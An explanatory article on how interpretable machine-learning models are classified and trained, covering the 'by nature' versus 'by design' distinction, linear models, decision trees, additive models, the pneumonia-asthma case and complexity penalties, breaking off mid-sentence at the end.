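# Interpretable by nature and interpretable by design: controlling how interpretable a model becomes during training

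## What separates a model that happens to be readable from one trained to be readable

The interpretability of a machine learning model is the degree to which a person can understand how it arrives at its predictions. Some models are easy to follow because they are small and simple, even though they were trained only for accuracy. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) calls these models "interpretable by nature", and uses "interpretable by design" for models whose training explicitly aims at readability.

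Plenty of software works well without anyone reading it. Burkart and Huber mention aircraft collision avoidance, which has run for years without explanations. It doesn't need them because engineers can describe the problem precisely and check whether the planes stay apart. But when a tool scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, somebody has to look at how it produces the scores, because people want them to be fair and nobody has a formula that settles what counts as fair.

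### Models, objectives and penalties

Supervised learning starts from examples that pair an input with the right answer. A widely used practice dataset gives the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 150 iris flowers, along with the species of each. A *model* is a function that takes such measurements and returns a prediction, in this case the species. Its *parameters* are the values set during training, such as the weight on each measurement in a linear formula or the cut-off at each fork of a decision tree. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that finds those values. The algorithm and the model are easy to mix up, and doing so causes much of the confusion over the word "interpretable".

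The quantity that the algorithm minimises is the *objective*. In the plainest case this is the average error over the *n* training examples, for instance the squared difference between prediction and truth:

objective = (1/n) × Σ (prediction for example i − true answer for example i)²

Algebra gives the exact minimum error for linear regression, but not for a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units connected by a great many weights. The training algorithm instead repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and usually reaches a good solution but not the best possible one.

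Nothing in that objective rewards a short formula or a small tree. A *penalty* does, by adding a charge for complexity:

objective = average error + λ × complexity

The complexity term might count the rules in a list or add up the sizes of the coefficients. The penalty strength, λ (lambda), sets how much weight that term gets relative to error. At λ = 0, only error matters. A rule stays in the model only if it lowers the error by more than the penalty it adds, and that penalty grows with λ. Anyone who needs a guaranteed limit on complexity can instead impose a *hard constraint*, such as at most five rules, whatever that does to the error.

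A *white-box model* is one whose parameters or rules a person can read to see how it reaches its predictions. Burkart and Huber define learning such a model as minimising error in the ordinary way, but searching only within a set of interpretable models, such as decision trees of depth three, where depth is the number of questions between the top of the tree and an answer. Anyone with access to a *black-box model* can print out its parameters, but a person cannot work out from them how the model reaches its predictions.

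People who want the accuracy of a black box often train one and then use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of it. A common method is to run the black box on the training inputs and fit a small decision tree to its predictions instead of the true answers. The tree is called a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the black box. The black box still makes the actual predictions, so wherever the two disagree, the tree explains a prediction that the black box did not make.

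In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs point out more generally that such methods explain a model that nobody trained to make the explanation valid. One of their examples is the probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to see whether they can recover some piece of information from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Training for interpretability is an attempt to ensure beforehand that the network uses the information an explanation finds in it.

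### By nature and by design

Burkart and Huber divide white-box models according to the algorithm that learns them. With the algorithms they call interpretable by nature, training "is not explicitly optimized to gain interpretability". These algorithms usually aim for high accuracy, and the result is readable because of the type of model they build. Examples include the classic decision-tree algorithms and plain logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Burkart and Huber add that the resulting models are easily understood only when they are also sparse, small and simple.

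Algorithms that are interpretable by design include interpretability in the training itself. The result is usually a white box, as with algorithms that are interpretable by nature. The difference, according to Burkart and Huber, is that algorithms interpretable by design "allow the degree of interpretability to be controlled or increased". This means the training includes a setting or a built-in pressure that affects readability as well as error.

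They list some general-purpose techniques for supplying one:

- **Sparsity** keeps the number of features, parameters or rules low, because people can hold only so much in mind at once, though a model that is too sparse will misdescribe the data.
- **Monotonicity** requires that raising a given input only ever moves the prediction one way, either as a hard constraint or as a soft one that the algorithm may break at a price.
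- **Ontologies**, which are formal vocabularies of a field's categories and the relations between them, let the model or its explanation use groupings that experts already know.
- **Combined penalties** charge for several of these things within a single objective.

For rules and trees, they add the blunter method of capping the number of rules or the size of the tree.

Burkart and Huber illustrate both kinds of model with the iris data. Their example of "by nature" is a decision tree of depth two. It labels a flower *setosa* if the petal is narrower than 0.8 cm and otherwise checks petal length. Their example of "by design" is a Bayesian rule list, an algorithm that weighs a stated preference for short lists of if–then rules against the data. Its list for *setosa* has two rules and a default. If the petal is wider than 0.8 cm, the probability of *setosa* is 1.2%; otherwise, if the petal is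 shorter than 2.45 cm, the probability is 97.4%; in all remaining cases it is 50%.

Both models are easy to read, and the tree is if anything easier, since the rule list needs a separate list for each species. The difference is that a user of the rule-list algorithm can strengthen the preference for brevity and get a shorter list. The tree is also not a pure example of a model that is interpretable by nature. The example uses trees of depth two and three to show that trees of this size are still comprehensible, but a person who caps the depth at two to keep the tree readable is limiting its size, which is one of the techniques on the "by design" list.

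### The borderline cases

The survey also sorts several dozen published algorithms into two tables, one for each category, but some placements do not fit the definitions.

The best known of these is the Lasso, a form of linear regression listed in the "by nature" table. Tibshirani (1996) introduced it in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* to address two problems with ordinary least squares. Least-squares predictions can vary too much from sample to sample, and the fitted model has a coefficient on every predictor when analysts would often prefer only the few that matter most. The Lasso minimises squared error while holding the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients below a bound *t*. Tibshirani notes that this is equivalent to adding λ times that sum to the error, which is the kind of penalty described above. As *t* shrinks, the coefficients shrink and some become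 exactly zero, which is why, according to the abstract, the Lasso "gives interpretable models".

So the Lasso has interpretation as a stated aim and a parameter that affects how interpretable the model is. Burkart and Huber say that requiring sparsity is a way to make linear models more interpretable. Their "by design" table also includes a closely related method, SLIM, which learns simple point scores by minimizing classification error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients. It is hard to see a principle that would make SLIM interpretable by design but the Lasso only interpretable by nature.

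There is still a case for calling the Lasso interpretable by nature. Tibshirani gives three methods for choosing *t*, and all of them look for the value with the lowest estimated prediction error, regardless of how many coefficients a doctor can keep in mind. In one example, he predicts the level of a prostate-cancer marker from eight clinical measurements. The value of *t* with the lowest estimated error leaves non-zero coefficients for only three of them, which are the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles. An analyst who uses the Lasso this way is aiming for accuracy and gets a shorter model as a side effect, which is what "by nature" means. Another analyst could use the same software for interpretability by design, setting *t* lower than the most accurate value because a committee has to read the result.

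The Mind the Gap Model, a method for finding the features that best distinguish groups, is a less defensible entry in the "by nature" table. *Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015) describes it as "placing interpretability criteria directly into the model", so that fitting optimises parameters related to interpretability. This is close to a paraphrase of "by design", so the entry looks like a plain mistake.

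Burkart and Huber classify 1R both ways, describing it among the "by nature" rule learners in their text but listing it under "by design" in their tables. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, built the program to find out how accurate very simple rules can be. 1R builds one candidate rule for each attribute, ranks the candidates by their error on the training data, and outputs a single rule about a single attribute. On the iris dataset, 1R was 93.5% accurate on unseen examples, compared with 93.8% for decision trees from a leading program of the time.

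1R appears in both lists, and there is a case for each. It uses only one attribute, which is about as severe a constraint on complexity as a rule learner can have, and this suggests interpretability by design. But the limit is built into the program and can't be raised to two or three attributes, and within that limit 1R selects its rule only by error. Holte does set a minimum number of examples for each interval when the program divides a numerical attribute, but only to avoid fitting noise. If "by design" requires that someone can control the degree of interpretability, the text is right and 1R is interpretable by nature, but if a deliberate restriction is enough, the table is right.

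Looking at the finished model cannot settle arguments like these, because the label does not describe that model. In the prostate example, Tibshirani also ran best-subset selection, an older procedure that keeps or drops whole predictors, and it selected the same three predictors as the Lasso. A reader given either three-term formula could not tell which procedure produced it or what the analyst wanted. Likewise, when the Lasso's bound is loose enough, it returns the ordinary least-squares solution, so a procedure with a setting for interpretability can produce exactly the same model as a procedure without one.

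Burkart and Huber's distinction therefore classifies the training procedure together with how someone uses it. "By design" means that someone could push for readability and did. The resulting model may be no more readable than a small tree that came about by luck. It may even be a black box, since Burkart and Huber extend the category to neural networks trained to be easier for a surrogate to imitate.

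### "By design", "intrinsic" and "inherent" elsewhere

The term "interpretability by design" is not used consistently. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the widely used textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar (2025) applies it to any training that yields an inherently interpretable model. His first example is using logistic regression instead of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. Burkart and Huber, however, put logistic regression in their "by nature" table.

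The two sources agree about logistic regression but differ in what they call "design". Molnar reasons that a learning algorithm which can only produce linear models has already confined its search to readable ones, so choosing that algorithm counts as design. Burkart and Huber's own formula for white-box learning, which restricts the set of models, would support that reading, but they reserve the word for adding a pressure towards readability during training. Molnar contrasts design with post-hoc methods, so the term covers more. This helps someone deciding whether to use a black box at all, but for someone who has chosen a linear model and wants a shorter one, it gives ordinary training and training for readability the same name.

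Molnar does not draw a strict line between interpretable models and models that need post-hoc interpretation. Interpreting a logistic regression usually means converting its coefficients into odds ratios after training, which is a kind of post-hoc work. Boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees and are normally considered a black box, become something like a sum of one-feature curves if each tree is limited to a single split.

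Work on language models has changed the distinction again. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components "lie on the critical computation path", so that changing them directly changes the output. This definition depends on how the model is built, whatever the purpose of its training. They therefore treat the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, as a prominent case of intrinsic design through modularity. They acknowledge that its standard versions exist mainly to scale large models with less computation, and that the routers spread the load evenly with little regard for meaning. If those versions are readable at all, they would be readable by nature in Burkart and Huber's terms.

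The test rules out surrogates and probes, which are outside the model's computation, but it cannot show whether a component within the computation means anything to a person. Every weight in an ordinary language model lies on some path of computation, and changing it can alter the output. The test therefore depends mostly on what counts as "interpretable", and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted definition or measure of interpretability.

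"Inherent" has nearly opposite meanings in different papers. Burkart and Huber use it for the by-nature case, where interpretability is "naturally given and therefore inherent". Madsen and colleagues use "inherent interpretability" for an interface that training has to create, and they optimise interpretability as a constraint alongside the language-modelling objective. Burkart and Huber would call that interpretable by design. When a paper describes its model as inherently or intrinsically interpretable, it is useful to check whether anything in the training encouraged interpretability and whether that pressure can be increased.

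### What a person is supposed to be able to read

All of these definitions assume that some models are readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) identifies several things this could mean and groups them under the term "transparency."

*Simulatability*, the strictest criterion, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation make sense by itself, such as a decision tree split labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a single solution. Linear regression has this property, but deep learning does not.

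A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A decision tree with thousands of nodes is too large to understand as a whole, but the path that any one case follows through it may be short. A linear model with a few terms is easy to compute by hand, but if an engineer constructed its inputs in elaborate ways, the terms may mean nothing to anyone else. Even a meaningful coefficient can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton denies that linear models, rule systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

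A model's type therefore guarantees very little about its readability, which is a problem for "by nature" as a category. Burkart and Huber partly concede this by requiring that the models be sparse, small and simple. Interpretability by design is meant to secure those properties when the data do not happen to produce them. The techniques they list serve different senses of transparency. Sparsity mostly helps with simulatability, while a shared vocabulary helps with decomposability and may not shorten the model at all.

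Lipton also remarks that people ask for interpretability when they care about something they cannot write down as a simple mathematical function. If they could, they might just put it into the objective and consider the problem solved. Interpretability by design adds a count of rules or a sum of coefficients to the objective, because nobody has a formula for a person's understanding. Gao and colleagues give the same warning about language models, where a sparse network can still contain features with no stable meaning that a person could name. Training can control the chosen measure, but only a test with readers can show whether their understanding changes with it.

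## Fit a transparent model first and see whether it can be read

It makes sense to check whether ordinary training already produces a readable model before adding anything to the objective. Linear models, small decision trees and additive models are usually quick to fit to tabular data. If one of them is accurate enough and its readers can follow it, there is no need to control interpretability.

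### How the models reach a prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature (an input such as age or petal length) by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here β is a starting value, and each weight is the change in the prediction when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Logistic regression treats the same sum as log-odds, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and −2.2 gives about 10%.

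CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm from 1984, grows a decision tree from the top. It tries every feature and every cut-off, splits the training examples where the two groups are purest, and repeats the search inside each group. For classes, it measures purity with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. The iris data contain 50 flowers of each of three species, so the index starts at 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. A cut at a petal width of 0.8 cm puts all the *setosa* on one side (index 0) and an even mix of the other two species on the other (index 0.5). The average, weighted by group size, falls to 0.33. When the tree reaches a set size, CART prunes the branches that add too little accuracy. Each remaining end group, called a leaf, predicts its most common class, or its average value if the target is a number.

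Burkart and Huber's tree of depth two starts with that cut at 0.8 cm. Their tree of depth three starts with petal length instead, at 2.45 cm. (The survey prints "petal width" for this cut, which must be a mistake, because hardly any iris has a petal that wide.) The deeper tree then splits on petal width at 1.75 cm, and finally on petal length again, at 4.95 cm for the narrower petals and 4.85 cm for the wider ones.

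The example flower is a *virginica* with a petal 5.1 cm long and 2.4 cm wide. In the smaller tree, its petal width of 2.4 cm is above 0.8 cm, so it is not a *setosa*, and petal length decides between the other two species. In the larger tree, its petal length of 5.1 cm is above 2.45 cm, its width is above 1.75 cm, and its length is also above 4.85 cm, which leads to a leaf labelled *virginica*. Neither tree uses the sepal measurements to classify this flower.

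A reader can draw the wrong conclusion even from trees this small. The two trees split first on different features, but either split separates all 50 *setosa* from the other 100 flowers, so CART scores them equally. The difference therefore isn't evidence that the trees distinguish *setosa* differently. The width check also doesn't change this flower's label. Among the flowers with narrower petals, four of the six with petals longer than 4.95 cm are *virginica*, so the tree labels a flower with a 5.1 cm petal *virginica* whatever the petal's width.

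Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found surplus conditions like this one in trees from textbooks and research papers, and even in trees that are provably optimal for accuracy and sparsity. They also proved that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains. Their algorithms remove the surplus conditions in negligible time, so it is worth running one before showing people a path as the reason for a decision.

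A generalised additive model (GAM) keeps the sum of the linear model but replaces each weight with a curve:

prediction = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The classic fitting procedure takes one feature at a time, fits its curve to whatever the other curves leave unexplained, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. Explainable boosting machines, a popular modern version, build each curve out of many shallow trees. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

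A plain GAM cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. GA²M adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. The algorithm first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining error and keeps the best few.

In the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a GA²M to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its output is in log-odds, and a starting value of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. The age curve adds about 0.35 for a patient of 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, that patient's total is about −0.85 or higher, which is a risk of about 30% or more.

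### Simple in different ways

These models are all supposed to be easy to read, but the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) argues in *ML interpretability* that they are easy to read for different reasons. He considers only whether a person can understand the function that a trained model computes, not whether that function is true of the world.

One more unit of a feature always changes a linear model's prediction by the same amount, so a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A tree's prediction in one region gives no information about its prediction in the next, so a reader has to start from the top and follow how the tree divides up all the possible inputs. Small trees are readable even though they are generally not linear, continuous or monotone, so none of these properties can be what makes a model readable. The only functions that both a tree and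 a linear model can represent exactly are constants, which come from a tree with no splits or a linear model whose weights are all zero.

Räz also looks at GAMs and at a method that combines stepwise regression with tree-like splitting. He concludes that interpretability falls as any of four things grows: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the irregularity of single-feature effects, and the complexity of interactions. He doubts that anyone can combine these into a single score. For example, a small tree can combine several features and stay clear, because it does so through a series of yes-or-no decisions. A model can therefore be readable even when three or more features interact, although nobody can plot the result.

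If Räz is right, someone has to specify what makes a model hard to read before a training algorithm can make it simpler. A penalty that removes features, for example, does little to help a reader who is struggling with a jagged curve.

Räz accepts that linear models depend heavily on which variables the analyst includes, but he sets this aside as a problem of understanding the world *with* a model. This keeps his argument focused but leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice, since people usually read a coefficient to learn something about patients or borrowers.

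### How reading fails when nothing is hidden

Size is the most obvious obstacle to reading a model. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, while a tree of depth eight can have 256. Even so, as Lipton observed, the path for any one case stays short. *Methods Overview* therefore recommends asking whether a model is readable as a whole, in its parts, or only in its individual predictions.

Additive models run into the same limit through their interactions. The pneumonia data have 46 features, which form 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues' model kept ten of those pairs, giving it 56 terms in all, which a reader can get through with some patience. Their second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. They call it intelligible, but they show only the six largest terms for each of three patients, which demonstrates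 that its individual predictions can be read but not that the whole model can.

Interactions also change what the single curves mean. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is lowest for the young, but the heat map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients. Anyone who reads only the age curve will underestimate the risk for those patients.

Other models are hard to read because of their inputs. A linear model can only be as clear as its features. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the example of images, where the weight on one pixel explains nothing about the decision. Heavily engineered features, such as the logarithm of a ratio of two averages, can be just as unclear, and Lipton warned about them. Burkart and Huber report an argument that linear models often need such features to match deep networks, along with the computer scientist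 Cynthia Rudin's reply that this is often untrue of structured data with meaningful features. A hospital table with columns for age and blood pressure is an example of such data.

Correlated features cause subtler trouble. They can reverse the sign of a coefficient, as in Lipton's vaccination example, and a small calculation shows how. Take four trucks and suppose that someone wants to predict their cargo:

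| Truck | Empty weight (t) | Loaded weight (t) | Cargo (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 19 | 10 |

With empty weight as the only feature, least squares gives cargo = 1 × empty weight, and the predictions are off by one or two tonnes. With both weights in the model, least squares gives cargo = 1 × loaded weight − 1 × empty weight, which is exactly right. The coefficient on empty weight has changed from +1 to −1, although the trucks are the same.

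Both coefficients are correct. Trucks that weigh more when empty do carry more cargo, but among trucks with the same loaded weight, those that weigh more when empty carry less. The coefficients measure different relationships, which the printed formula doesn't show. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a case in which the second feature contains only noise that also contaminates the first. The best model subtracts this noise, so the noise feature gets a weight as large as the useful feature's.

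One remedy is to report each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight in the model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) credits this method to Haufe and colleagues and shows that it gives the noise feature no importance. For the trucks, the covariance with cargo is 7.5 for loaded weight and 2.5 for empty weight, both positive, as a haulier would expect.

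When features nearly duplicate each other, the weights also become arbitrary. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, then 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ all give the same predictions and therefore the same error. The problem is worse when a model fits a curve to each feature, because one feature's curve can imitate another's. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrate this in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, using artificial data in which the target depends directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆, and X₅ is roughly the square of X₃. An additive model given the right three features had a test error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error only to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would conclude that X₃ affects the target directly.

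Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, respond by adding a training penalty on the correlation between the fitted curves. They report that the correlation falls without much loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried the penalty on a two-feature example and found the curves less correlated but still nonlinearly dependent on each other. They suggest showing experts several equally good models instead of one.

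### Is linear regression a white box?

In *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, Salih and Wang (2024) answer no and give eight reasons, which vary widely in strength. They recommend treating linear models the same way as complex ones.

Two of them apply to any linear model, however carefully someone has prepared the data. The first is that the model fits a straight line. Salih and Wang give the example of hotel bookings in a tourist city, which rise with temperature up to a point and then fall, so any single coefficient will have the wrong sign for part of the range. The second is that a coefficient describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, so adding a background variable such as age or sex, or adjusting the other features for it first, changes what every coefficient means. The truck example shows the same thing with data that has no flaws.

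Analysts often rescale features to a common range, and they can convert the resulting weights back to the original units if they kept the scaling constants. For example, if the standard deviation of age is 15 years, a weight of 0.6 per standard deviation is 0.04 per year. Salih and Wang object that weights on rescaled features no longer refer to years or kilograms, but this is a problem only when the data was badly prepared and the constants weren't kept.

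Near-duplicate columns are also partly a data preparation problem, since an analyst can often drop or merge them. Salih and Wang reply that medical researchers usually want to keep all their features because each has its own clinical meaning. Their reply is fair, and the instability remains when researchers keep near-duplicate columns for that reason.

A linear model can show a rejected mortgage applicant what counted against them, because each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's own value is exactly what that feature added to the score. Salih and Wang mistakenly deny this on the grounds that the coefficients are averages over the training data. *Methods Overview* adds that subtracting each feature's average contribution gives the Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among features. Salih and Wang also object that logistic regression does not show what each feature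 contributes to each class. With two classes it does, because whatever a feature adds to the log-odds of one class it subtracts from the log-odds of the other.

Their last two reasons are that people misread confidence intervals and that linear models can be unfair to minorities. Both are grounds for caution, but a person can still read an unfair model.

Salih and Wang concede that all their points could apply to every machine learning model, which undercuts the recommendation. They show that coefficients need more careful interpretation than people give them, but a reader can still check a linear model's arithmetic by hand, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

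### The pneumonia case

The best-known example of a readable model revealing a problem comes from the mid-1990s, when a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare compared methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

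The pattern was real. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A system that sent them home because their predicted risk was low could have killed them. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern and worried that they had also learned others that nobody could see. It chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single weight that anyone could change.

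Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their GA²M to data on 14,199 of these patients. The model reproduced the known asthma problem and revealed others, since it also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The chest pain pattern had gone unnoticed because the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The GA²M was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

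Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object that this leaves the underlying problem in place. The data showed how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but the users wanted to know who would survive at home. Caruana (2022) makes a compatible point in a set of slides, saying that the unrepaired model is good enough for a health insurer but not for decisions about treatment.

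Lasko and colleagues diagnose the problem better. Redrawing one curve helps asthmatics, but the data still don't show how other patients would have fared without a hospital bed. The model's transparency let people see that asthma had a negative weight. They recognised that weight as dangerous because they already knew something about asthma and intensive care. A reader without that knowledge might have mistaken it for a medical discovery.

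Newer work has strengthened the case for trying additive models. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one with pairwise terms on 300 tabular datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. On 40 datasets, they also removed a connected region from the training data and tested the model inside that region. Its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program. But these results only measure accuracy. The model includes every pair of features, so a reader would have 1,225 surfaces to inspect for a dataset with 50 features. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) addresses this tension between accuracy and readability with a penalty that controls how far the model may depart from a plain sum of curves, which makes the model interpretable by design.

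Caruana and colleagues saw the risk curve jump at ages 67 and 86 and could not tell whether the jumps were real. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops calibrated uncertainty estimates that should help answer such questions. Even an accurate curve may not satisfy a specialist. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) notes that additive models can give explanations that do not fit an expert's knowledge.

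### Deciding whether to change the training

All this suggests an order of work:

1. Write down the decision that the model will inform, and check that the data contain outcomes under that decision. Settle whether readers need the whole model or only reasons for single cases, and how much extra error is acceptable.
2. Keep features in units that the readers use, drop those that nobody can name, and list the groups that are strongly correlated.
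3. Fit a linear or logistic model, a small tree and an additive model, with boosted trees as a benchmark, and compare their errors on examples held back from training.
4. Refit each candidate on random resamples of the data, and again without one member of each correlated group. Note which signs, splits and curves change.
5. Have someone who knows the field go through the terms and mark any that look wrong.

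A naturally interpretable model is enough if it is accurate enough, short enough to read and stable when refitted, and the expert has no objections to it. If the problem lies in the first two steps, fixing it requires different data or features, because a training penalty can't give meaning to an unnamed feature or show what would have happened to patients who weren't sent home if they had been.

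Changing the training is the right response when the data are sound but the model is too long, divides an effect arbitrarily between correlated features, or has a curve that runs in a direction experts know to be wrong. If CART produces an inaccurate or sprawling tree, it is worth searching properly for a small, accurate one before turning to a black box. CART never revises an early split, and *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) points out that it may need many later splits to undo a bad one. On a standard test problem shown in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), CART produced a tree with 16 leaves, while an algorithm that optimises accuracy and size together needed nine. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) criticises CART's inventor for judging all decision trees by the ones his algorithm could find.

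## Choose what to measure and how to build it into training

An algorithm that searches for a small, accurate decision tree needs a definition of "small". It could use the number of leaves or the depth, but a tree with fewer leaves than another can be deeper. Whatever goes into the objective is a *proxy measure*, a computable stand-in for how hard a person will find the model to understand.

### What each proxy leaves out

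| Proxy | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero coefficients | Terms in a linear model | Whether the features mean anything or are correlated |
| Leaves | End groups of a tree | How many questions lead to each one |
| Depth | Questions on a tree's longest path | How many other paths there are |
| Number of rules | Rules in a list or set | How long and how entangled the rules are |
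| Rule length | Conditions in a rule | How many rules there are |
| Average path length | Conditions checked for a typical case | The size of the whole model, and the unusual cases |
| Active neurons | Units that respond to a given input | What each unit responds to |
| Circuit size | Units or connections that carry out one behaviour | What the units mean, and the rest of the network |

Some measures for trees are interchangeable. When every split has two branches, the number of leaves is one more than the number of splits, so penalizing either gives the same result, as *Branches* (2024) points out. Depth can vary even when the number of leaves is fixed. A tree with nine leaves can have a depth of four, or of eight if every split cuts off a single leaf.

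Average path length depends on the data as well as the tree. Burkart and Huber's smaller iris tree classifies the 50 *setosa* with one question and the other 100 flowers with two, for an average of 1.67. Their larger tree averages 2.33. The average is a sensible measure for people who look up single predictions, but it hides a long path if only a few cases, such as a handful of loan applications, follow it.

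A common measure of size for rules is the total number of conditions. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) uses it as a proxy for the effort of inspecting a model, but also reports the number of rules and their average length, since ten rules with two conditions each have the same total as two rules with ten each. It takes accuracy into account before comparing sizes, since an empty rule set would otherwise always score best.

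The total is less suitable for an ordered list, because a case that matches the first rule never reaches the others. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) suggests that the average number of conditions checked is a "more honest measure" for such a list. In an unordered set, several rules can apply to the same case, so Burkart and Huber also list *overlap*, the number of examples that satisfy more than one rule.

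Rewriting a model in another form can change its measured size without changing its predictions. A full tree of depth three has seven splits, but the same tree written as eight rules has 24 conditions. Comparing sizes is therefore safest within one family of models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) does this in a large benchmark, counting non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees.

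*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes *decision complexity*, a measure for all model families that counts the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. This is the number of nodes in a tree, features in a linear model, or connections in a neural network. An eight-leaf tree and a linear model with 15 features both score 15, but a reader can follow the tree by answering a few yes-or-no questions, whereas the linear model requires 15 multiplications. The measure is therefore of limited use for comparing interpretability across families.

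Counts measure interpretability least well in neural networks. A network may use few neurons on each input, yet many of them may be *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis that dense connections cause polysemanticity, which is one reason researchers penalise or limit connections as well as activity. A small circuit for one behaviour is easier to trace, but it doesn't explain the network's other behaviours.

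### Four ways to put a measure into training

With any of these measures, a hard constraint means minimising error subject to complexity ≤ *k*, and a penalty means minimising error + λ × complexity.

A *Bayesian prior* assigns each model a probability before training, with higher probabilities for simpler models. Training then looks for the model that is most probable given the data:

maximise P(data | model) × P(model)

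A *fixed structure* restricts the search to models of one form. For example, an additive model is a sum of one-feature curves, and a concept bottleneck computes every prediction from a layer of named concepts. The bottleneck's predictions have the form f(g(x)), where g turns the input into concepts and f turns the concepts into a prediction. A model keeps its fixed structure however training turns out, but the structure usually has no setting for how readable the model should be. The additive formula doesn't keep the curves smooth or the number of features low, so people often combine it with a limit or a penalty.

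The prior looks different from the penalty but works in much the same way. Maximising a product is equivalent to minimising the negative of its logarithm, which splits into a sum:

minimise −log P(data | model) − log P(model)

The first term measures error, since it is large when the model gives low probability to what happened. The second penalizes complexity. If each extra rule halves a model's prior probability, −log P(model) rises by log 2, or about 0.69, with every rule, which is exactly a penalty on the number of rules. In an objective that uses the average error over *n* examples, the penalty strength is λ = 0.69/n, which is 0.00069 for 1,000 examples and 0.000069 for 10,000. The same prior therefore allows longer models as data accumulate, unlike a fixed limit of, say, five rules.

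A prior can also express a preferred model size. Burkart and Huber describe a rule learner, Bayesian Or's of And's, that uses a Poisson distribution for the size of the model. With mean μ, going from *m* rules to *m* + 1 adds log((m + 1)/μ) to the size penalty. If the mean is three, the fourth rule adds 0.29 and the tenth adds 1.20, while going from one rule to two lowers the penalty by 0.41. An ordinary penalty adds the same amount for every rule and never rewards length itself.

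The choice between a limit and a penalty is more contested. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning researchers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements and keep penalties for preferences. One reason is that people can't tell from a value of λ how large the resulting model will be, so they have to find the right value by trial and error. Training a network with at least half its weights at zero took seven full runs with a penalty, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it.

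A constrained method can do this in one run by adjusting λ during training:

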